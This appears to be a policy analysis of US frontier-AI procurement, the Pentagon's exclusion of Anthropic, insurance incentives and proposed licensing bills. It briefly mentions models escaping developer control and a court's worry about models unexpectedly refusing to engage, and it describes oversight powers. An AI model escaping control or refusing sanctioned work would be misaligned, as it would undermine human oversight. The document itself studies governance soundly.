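In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) put Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT on its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue from which other agencies can order. It has also agreed discounts with several developers, including Meta, under a programme called OneGov. Agencies don't have to use these deals. A GSA official describes them mainly as a way to draw agencies' attention to options, according to Nextgov's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026). The Defense Department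 signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to Government Executive (2025). Together, the two agencies had agreements with five developers, out of the five to ten that Ball and Ramakrishnan count nationwide.

GSA's newest agreement with OpenAI halves the price of usage for 27 months from October 2026, with no minimum purchase. This large a discount is surprising because the models of group buying suggest that sellers offer little to a group that can't promise them its business. OpenAI may hope that agencies will get used to its products and keep using them after the discount ends. GSA has invited more developers to offer deals, so it shows no sign of wanting to limit their number.

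Security checks are more selective. Cloud services that handle federal data generally need authorisation under the FedRAMP programme. Claude received the programme's highest level for unclassified data in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's clearance for classified projects took 18 months of vetting, and cloud providers and the military also test each new Claude model before using it. A start-up might not survive an 18-month wait, but only classified work requires that clearance. These checks mostly protect the government's own data and systems.

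So do most of GSA's contract terms. Its first draft, in March 2026, would have banned AI components from foreign companies and let the government use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". After criticism from industry, GSA removed the ban in June and pulled back from the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it applies only when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data directly.

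Under the clause, contractors must keep government data separate from other customers' data and may not train models on it without permission. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, they must also report security incidents within 72 hours and give officials a way to oversee the system and intervene. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may also test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and may stop using it at any time.

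Human oversight could help a member of the public whose application an AI system mishandles. But none of these requirements would stop another customer from using the same model to plan a cyberattack. Officials could check for that danger under their right to test for "safety", though the clause gives them no power over the developer's other sales.

### A buyer that punished a supplier's limits

The Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, objected to Anthropic's limits on the use of its model Claude, and in autumn 2025 it told the company to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated the mass surveillance that AI makes possible.

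On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it at all. The ban on contractors threatened far more than the government's own purchases, because Google holds a military AI contract and also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The California court later ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose the ban on contractors.

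The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. It had not based the decision on a failed safety test, and its remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust the company.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation under the first, which requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers any person who may "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation whatever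 the developer's motive.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government urged it in November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Contractors can still use Claude for other work, but the boundary is unclear and some may drop Claude entirely.

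It is unclear how much the exclusion has hurt Anthropic. The company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court was sceptical of the company's claim of reputational harm, noting that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

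The ruling could discourage developers from building safeguards into models they sell to the military. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* also quotes the majority's worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. An unexpected refusal during a battle could cost lives, but the department can test a model for such refusals before deploying it, and the California court found that the government's record did not explain why testing would not be enough.

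In the circle model, a sponsor that counts only its members' gains will not ask for a safeguard that protects outsiders. The Defense Department went further by punishing a supplier that insisted on such a safeguard. One of the two disputed limits protected Americans from surveillance, and a national government might be expected to want that protection for its own citizens. Officials could reply that elected lawmakers should decide what surveillance is acceptable. That is a good argument if the law keeps up with the technology, which Anthropic doubted.

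Competition among developers made it easier for the department to reject a safeguard. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed it as "safety theater". With only one capable supplier, the department would have had to accept the limits, do without the system or try to compel the supplier.

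### Alliances that share forms

Local governments have much less bargaining power. Companies were reluctant to answer San José's questions about privacy and their use of data, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition*. The city invited other agencies to work together, and about 50 attended the first meeting in November 2023. By August 2025 the group, the GovAI Coalition, had grown to more than 850 public agencies.

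The GovAI Coalition offers its members standard contract clauses and a vendor questionnaire, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*. Vendors use the questionnaire to state what a system is for, how it can be configured and what data they used to train it. Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the questionnaire and the clauses critical to reforming how governments buy AI, in an article co-written by a San José employee.

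But the Coalition does not select suppliers for its members. Each agency decides whether to use the forms, and it can still buy from a vendor that won't fill them in. A vendor that refuses loses sales only to the agencies that insist on the forms. Members have also shared more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts. This may save them a lot of negotiation, but there is little public evidence that the Coalition has changed what vendors disclose or how they build their products.

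The Federation of American Scientists analysed 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Standard boilerplate made up 77% of them, while 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. That is an average of nearly one transparency provision per contract and about one cybersecurity provision for every two. These figures don't measure whether the Coalition's templates work. AI contracts in another dataset last seven years on average, so many contracts now in force may be older than the templates.

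The Coalition for Health AI, a health care alliance whose members include hospital systems and technology companies, has published a standard "model card" for developers to describe their products, but it does not buy AI on its members' behalf. Patients take no part in the sale of an AI system, but a hospital may have to pay for bad treatment, so it has some reason to demand protection for patients. Because the coalition includes sellers, its standards may suit established companies, a risk also found in self-regulating professions.

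### Do these buyers affect who enters?

None of these buyers seems large enough to determine who develops frontier AI. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $50 million per half-year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 180 times that half-yearly amount on computing and infrastructure.

GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access for about 3.5 million federal employees. If the government paid $20 a month for each of them, it would spend $840 million a year. If five developers split that equally, each would get $84 million per half-year, or 1.4% of the $5.93 billion Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Agencies could spend much more if they start running AI agents all day, but spending would have to be many times higher before their choices determined whether a developer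 could afford to build its next model.

GSA admitted most developers in the field, as Che and Gale would predict. This is weak evidence of excess entry, because the developers it admitted had already built their models and had plenty of other customers.

The evidence on quality is mixed. GSA demands a lot of protection for its data, and nobody has measured whether the benefits justify the cost. It also relaxed several requirements after companies objected, which a sponsor in Che and Gale's model would not need to do. Buyers may require too little safety to prevent harm to outsiders. The terms of GSA and the GovAI Coalition mainly address the needs of the buying agencies and the people they serve, and the Defense Department wanted fewer limits than its supplier did.

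### When insurance would raise safety

Unlike buyers, insurers have a reason to care about harm to outsiders. If a developer is legally liable for such harm, its insurer pays, up to the policy's limit. But the developer may then take less care because somebody else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses more than make up for moral hazard. Insurers can, for example, inspect developers, charge risky ones more or refuse to cover them. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

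Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, for which it would be liable. A safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance, preventing $2.5 billion of expected damage a year. The table shows what the developer itself would save by adopting the safeguard if premiums equal the losses the insurer expects.

| Insurance | Developer's saving from the safeguard |
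|---|---|
| None | $0.25 billion |
| Full cover, and the insurer can verify the safeguard | $2.5 billion |
| Full cover, but the insurer cannot verify the safeguard | Nothing |

Without insurance, the developer ignores most of the damage because it can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Full insurance solves the problem if the insurer can see the safeguard and lower the premium for it. If the insurer can't do this, insurance makes the problem worse, because the developer would reject even a $200 million safeguard that it would have bought without insurance.

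The developer would not buy full cover voluntarily, because the premium without the safeguard would be $5 billion a year, while its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. A policy that paid out only $50 billion would not help much either, because adopting the safeguard would save the developer at most $0.5 billion, even if the insurer could verify it.

Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophes that harm people other than customers. Developers already have a reason to prevent ordinary product failures, because they may lose business. Trout gives other reasons why frontier AI developers may take too little care. They are racing for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, not just its own. Developers may also spend too little on safety research because rivals can benefit from it without paying.

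Trout does not expect the insurance market to correct these problems on its own. Insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks of this kind. Critics of regulation by insurance also point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Trout therefore recommends a law requiring cover for catastrophes, written to encourage a single specialised insurer for the few major developers. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, which its policyholders own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned.

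Such an insurer would still have to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. With no past catastrophes to learn from, it would have to rely on the same imperfect tests as a licensing body.

The mandate would also give the insurer much the same power over entry. Today a developer that cannot get cover for catastrophes can go without it, but under the mandate it could not legally operate. If established developers owned the only insurer, they could keep out a newcomer by charging a very high premium. They would also have a legitimate reason to charge newcomers more, because they would share the cost of a disaster and would know less about a new company's safety record. The government could review premiums and refusals to prevent abuse, but it would need to understand the risks well enough to judge what premium was fair.

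## Current proposals compared

No American law requires a developer to get a licence before selling a frontier AI model. But by early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted several bills that would let the government reject or stop a model, and Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed milder rules. The plans differ most in what a developer may do before officials decide whether its model is safe.

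### Licensing proposals since 2023

OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That year Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, one of the first detailed plans. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials would know what developers were building, and a way to make developers comply. The strongest compliance option they discussed was requiring a licence to release a model, and possibly another to develop it. In 2024 *Certified Safe* laid out an approval process in which the largest projects would need permission before a big training run and again before release.

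Early bills in Congress did not become law. The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have created a review office in the Commerce Department, and its drafters wrote that new requirements should not keep new companies out. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy for every developer whose systems crossed a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

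The prospects have improved since the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everybody votes. Any bill the present Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will have to start again.

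### The proposals side by side

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, comes closest to a full licence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and describes the bill as the Trump administration's current practice turned into law. Private verification organisations would test the models.

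The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill is a discussion draft, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner has a separate plan with the same name (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

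The FRONTIER Act has been before the House since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require frontier developers to register, publish a safety framework, report incidents and undergo an annual audit, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Developers could release a model without permission, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In November Representative Lori Trahan published a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not joined it by 4 December.

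Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a model before release. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is a framework and not yet a bill. Under it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve smaller ones.

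The two companies' plans would give officials less power. Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill under which only a federal judge could halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reads OpenAI's June blueprint as giving an evaluator no power to block a release and letting developers go ahead once a deadline has passed.

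The last design leaves most of the work to private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the state set the results it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require developers to hire one. Bova and colleagues built their model on this idea.

| Proposal | Who decides, and whom they answer to | Who or what it covers | Approval before release? | Who assesses | How officials can stop a sale |
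|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator, under the president | Advanced models | Yes | Private verification organisations | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce regulator, under the president | Frontier models, including those in internal use | Testing comes first, and the Secretary can block | Government staff inside companies | Block a release or issue an emergency order |
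| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, under the president | Frontier developers, with revenue lines at $50 million and $5 billion | No | Private auditors with a federal licence | Emergency order |
| American AI Security Act | NSA and Commerce, under the president | Models that Commerce's rules will define | Yes, unless the review is late | NSA | Make release depend on NSA recommendations |
| National AI Charter Act | Congress for large companies, a new authority for others | "AI companies", not yet defined | Yes, for high-risk systems | Federal testing centres | Refuse renewal after 10 years, or order a shutdown |
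| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Very large models from the biggest developers | No | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Court order |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after an evaluation | The most capable systems | No | An evaluator without blocking power | The evaluator cannot |
| Regulatory markets | Private regulator, under the state | Firms the state chooses | Depends on the private regulator | Private regulator that the developer hires | Withdraw the private regulator's licence, or act directly |
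| Managed competition | Sponsor, for its buyers | Suppliers that want the buyers' business | Selection comes before buyers choose | Sponsor | Drop the supplier |

The AI proposals set no quota for developers, so the number in the market would depend on how many had the ability and money to meet the conditions. In managed competition, by contrast, a sponsor can choose how many suppliers it wants, such as three.

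### How much evidence it takes to stop a model

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. FRONTIER defines catastrophic risk using the same two figures, but it would let the Commerce Secretary act without going to a judge first.

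The effect of a approval rule depends heavily on how likely harm must be before a model is blocked. Suppose that releasing a model would bring society $1 billion if it is safe and cost $100 billion if it is dangerous. By the approval formula given earlier, release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 1/101, or about 1%. If a judge required proof that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, every model with a chance between 1% and 50% would go on sale. A licensing body could refuse these models because the developer would have to prove its case. At a 10% chance of danger, nine out of ten refusals would block a safe model. Refusing would still be right, because release would bring an expected gain of $0.9 billion and an expected loss of $10 billion.

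Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents the leading developers have disclosed has caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The draft's thresholds would therefore let officials investigate many warnings but act on very few. This is reasonable if warnings usually lead to repairs, but it is dangerous if the first incident to meet a threshold is also the worst.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But it covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began during a test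 and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

SAFE would have covered that model, because its evaluators would test systems before companies used them internally. It also goes further than the other proposals in controlling the speed of development. The federal testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the resources used to make them, and could require human oversight of AI research. SAFE comes closest to the common limit on research that Gan analysed, though the draft leaves CAISI to decide how strict the limits should be.

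Anthropic has since moved in this direction. On 30 November, six weeks after the press reported its draft bill, its chief executive Dario Amodei published an outline that included independent testing, evaluators inside companies and government authority to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If a developer normally took 180 days to build each generation and could do nothing useful during the wait, each generation would instead take 240 to 270 days. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the older model.

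Fines would matter less than the power to stop a sale. PolicyRisk gives $10 million as the maximum civil penalty for violating a FRONTIER emergency order. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than two hours, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the criminal penalties for the same offence. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine a developer up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, which is about 15% of daily revenue for a developer of that size.

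### Who hires the evaluator

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This rules out the crudest bribes, but an evaluator could still worry that a developer who gets a bad report will hire someone else next year.

Let f be the value of the business that an evaluator would lose by failing a client. If it passes a dangerous system, the state finds out with probability q and the evaluator then loses R. An evaluator that thinks there is a probability p of danger, and cares only about money, will pass the system when

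f > p × q × R

or when p is below f/(qR). With $5 million of business at stake, a one-in-ten chance of discovery and a loss of $100 million, the evaluator passes anything with less than a 50% chance of being dangerous. If the state discovered every mistake, the figure would fall to 5%. To bring it down to 1% with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the evaluator would have to stand to lose $5 billion, far more than a small testing company owns. Better detection would do more than a bigger penalty on paper.

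FRONTIER has some protection against this problem. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the auditors, who would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry. The regulator could also take away a licence, according to another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

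These rules deal mainly with who may be an auditor. The Gujarat experiment, in which inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements, suggests that checking the work matters at least as much. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, because developers now produce their own safety evaluations or choose the outside assessor. This is closer to the other half of the Gujarat reform, which paid auditors from a central fund. Developers would no longer control the evaluators' fees, but the clearinghouse would need its own incentive to reward accuracy.

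Government evaluators under SAFE or the American AI Security Act would not depend on a developer for their next contract. Gottheimer also argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Officials may still hope for a well-paid job at a developer, and staff who work inside a company every day may come to see its problems as its managers do.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary private regulation. Developers that met a private body's standards would be protected from some lawsuits over what customers did with their models. California's SB 813 originally proposed a similar arrangement in 2025, in which private organisations would certify developers and those that passed would gain a legal defence. AB 1405, from the same year, would require auditors to enrol with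 the state and follow rules of conduct. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's draft borrows from California's recently passed AI laws. Illinois will require annual audits under SB 315, but not as a condition of release.

Protection from lawsuits can weaken safety in areas the certificate doesn't cover. In the earlier insurance example, the uninsured developer would buy a $200 million safeguard to reduce its risk of ruinous damages. If a certificate protected the developer from the lawsuit without requiring the safeguard, the developer would have no financial reason to buy it. Ball's bargain therefore needs a demanding standard that somebody keeps up to date. SAFE would instead make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, although a developer still cannot pay more than it owns.

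Private regulation can resemble managed competition, since a private body sets conditions and several firms compete under them. But Enthoven's sponsor spends its members' money and rejects plans that offer them poor value, whereas the developer in a regulatory market chooses and pays its regulator. The private regulator doesn't bargain over prices, and a customer that dislikes its standards cannot replace it. Che and Gale expect too much quality because a sponsor wants things its members value, but that reason doesn't apply here. A private regulator will require only as much safety as the state makes it require, or as it needs to protect its reputation.

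### Which way each design would probably err

None of these designs has yet operated as a permanent system for frontier AI, so their likely errors have to be inferred from incentives.

A public licensing body like the one in MONITOR would probably admit too few developers and make newcomers wait longest, because its officials would be blamed for disasters but not for keeping competitors out. It would probably be strictest about dangers that people could trace to a particular model. This prediction about safety is less certain than the one about market entry, because the regulator would sit in a department whose head the president can fire. Under a president who wanted rapid releases, the same body might approve dangerous models easily.

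SAFE's embedded evaluators would learn a lot about the companies where they worked. That should reduce mistakes about established developers, but it would probably also give those developers the advantage of familiarity that Carpenter described.

Jayapal's charters could both hinder and help market entry. A company worth $1 billion would need a vote in Congress, where established companies have lobbyists and newcomers usually have little support. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, so Google would have to separate its models from its data centres. Cloud companies would then have less reason to favour their own models, which might help independent developers. The separation might also drive some of the largest developers out of the market, because they would have to rent computing power they now own. Charter fees would fund the new authority, giving it a mild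 financial reason to approve smaller companies.

FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft would probably leave the number of developers close to what the market would produce, because developers can release a system unless somebody intervenes. That number is too high in the circle model with external harm. Both proposals would probably err on safety by giving too little protection against dangers that officials cannot prove in time.

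Leland's argument that an industry will set its own standard too high does not fit Anthropic's draft well, because the rules in the company's June framework would exempt small newcomers and so would be a poor way to keep rivals out. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks Anthropic put its business interests first by offering Congress transparency, with little enforcement, in exchange for overriding important state laws. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author on entity-based regulation, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it pretty reasonable. He thought it was weaker than FRONTIER in its shutdown power and in the authority it gives officials to write rules, but better in requiring ongoing audits.

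Private evaluators that compete for clients would probably admit too many developers and do too little for outsiders. But if the state licensed only two or three evaluators, they could admit too few developers. Developers might have to queue for an audit, and an evaluator with more work than it could handle would have little reason to take on an unknown start-up. FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office monitor whether there were enough auditors.

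### Just above a threshold

Most proposals try to protect small companies by exempting them. Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer that trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The effect on a company near the revenue threshold depends on how much of the compliance cost is fixed.

Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, regardless of size, and each would otherwise keep 10% of its revenue as profit. All four companies in the table train very large models, and the three smaller ones spend less than $1 billion on research.

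| Annual AI revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue | Profit after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $499 million | None | 0% | $49.9 million |
| $501 million | $20 million | 4.0% | $30.1 million |
| $699 million | $20 million | 2.9% | $49.9 million |
| $50 billion | $20 million | 0.04% | $4.98 billion |

A company just above the revenue threshold spends a hundred times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the largest company does. Growing from $499 million to $501 million in revenue cuts its profit by 40%, and its revenue has to reach $699 million before its profit recovers. A company in that range would do better to turn customers away or sell itself to a larger developer that already pays for compliance.

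Congress could remove the trap by phasing the cost in. A developer would pay five cents for each dollar of revenue above $500 million, reaching the full $20 million at $900 million, and a public fund would pay the rest. The developer's profit would then keep rising with revenue. At $501 million in revenue, the public would cover $19.95 million for the company, which is cheap if it keeps another competent developer in the market but wasteful if the market already has too many.

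A fast-growing developer would be in the trap only briefly. A company whose revenue doubled every year would grow from $500 million to $699 million in about six months. At the fourteenfold annual growth in Anthropic's prospectus, that increase would take a month and a half. The fixed cost is a bigger burden for a specialist that trains a large model for a limited market and expects to stay about the same size.

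The problem is much worse at FRONTIER's lower threshold of $50 million, where the same $20 million would take 40% of a company's revenue. Companies near that threshold would therefore need much lighter duties than the largest companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the $50 million test first appeared in a June draft that preceded FRONTIER, as part of the definition of a frontier developer. Comparable state laws used revenue only to decide which frontier developers counted as large.

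Unlike paperwork, a delay can take the same share of revenue from large and small companies. If a new model would bring in half of a company's revenue and a review held it back for 60 days, the company with $501 million in annual revenue would lose about $41 million and the one with $50 billion about $4.1 billion, roughly 8% in each case. Size then matters mainly because the larger company can borrow or rely on sales of its older products, whereas the smaller one may run out of cash.

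### Objections to licensing, and the replies

Tom Wheeler, former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in a 2023 Brookings article that AI licences would protect the companies already in the lead. Industry has objected to lighter rules on similar grounds. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties in the June draft that became FRONTIER.

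The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone. This is a good answer for a company that builds an application on somebody else's model. It is less convincing for a company that hopes to reach the frontier, which will cross any sensible threshold before it gets there, as its investors know.

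Exempting small companies also creates a safety risk. An American company that followed the leaders as cheaply as MiniMax or Z.ai could stay well below Anthropic's $1 billion threshold for research spending. If it gave its model away, it might also earn too little to reach the revenue threshold. Its model could still be dangerous if it came close enough to the frontier.

Revenue tests can also be slow to apply. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act would cover a company only if it earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system that cost more than $100 million to train. If "system" means a particular model and not the whole product line, a new model would be exempt in its first year on sale, which may be most of a frontier model's useful life. A test based on computing power applies as soon as training ends, though it can miss a model that becomes dangerous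 through later improvements that use little computing power. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) includes a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European one, and the Under Secretary could revise the bill's thresholds later.

The second common objection is delay, which proposals usually address with a deadline. The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days, which it can extend by another 30. If the government does not finish in time, the developer may release its model. President Trump's June executive order does not include this guarantee.

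A review deadline protects developers from delay, but if the agency is understaffed, it can also put unreviewed models on sale. Suppose the NSA can complete four reviews every 60 days and developers submit six models in that time. With automatic release at the deadline, two of the six go on sale without a finished review. Under a licence with no deadline, the backlog grows by two models every 60 days, so after a year 12 models are waiting and the last of them needs another 180 days. The American AI Security Act would also require a review after a substantial modification, so submissions could easily outnumber new models. An understaffed agency could choose which models to let through unexamined, and it would probably choose those from developers it knew. More examiners would help both developers and the public, and developers' fees could pay for them, as drug companies' fees do at the FDA.

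Government can also be slow to write rules. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the proposal's biggest problem, although its emergency powers would begin almost immediately. FRONTIER gives officials 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, covering developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors and what counts as a substantial change. This shorter timetable is easier to meet because FRONTIER sets no binding safety standard for the models themselves.

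Requiring approval from several gatekeepers can also produce more refusals than any of them intended. None of the three main bills overrides stronger state laws, so a state could add its own approval requirement. In the earlier example, one evaluator approved 90% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones. If a developer needed approval from two such evaluators, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 81% of safe systems and 4% of dangerous ones. Blocking more safe systems to stop more dangerous ones could be worthwhile when a system has catastrophic potential, but might not be for an ordinary product. Anthropic's draft would avoid some duplication by overriding certain state laws, but its critics think it would put too little in their place.

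The hardest objection to answer is that officials with the discretion to refuse a model can also use it to punish a company they dislike. The California court's ruling in Anthropic's favour shows that this is a real risk. Bullock thinks that even someone who takes safety seriously could have good reason to prefer weaker rulemaking and shutdown powers if they distrust the executive branch.

Published criteria solve only part of the problem. FRONTIER would require officials to propose their rules openly and consider comments, so a small developer could read what the government wanted without being invited to a briefing. But rules cannot spell out every danger in advance, and emergency powers exist for those nobody foresaw. SAFE would also let CAISI limit growth in capabilities. There is no agreed way to measure that growth, so two companies could disagree with CAISI, and with each other, about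 whether the same model had exceeded its limit.

Anthropic's draft limits discretion by requiring the Commerce Department to go to a federal judge to suspend a model and barring every other agency from suspending one. The government would have to present evidence before it stopped a sale, and the developer could respond. No judge reviewed the evidence before the June letter took Anthropic's models off sale. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours in urgent cases, so the delay need not be long. However, a judge would know less than CAISI about whether a safeguard works and would probably rely on experts from both sides.
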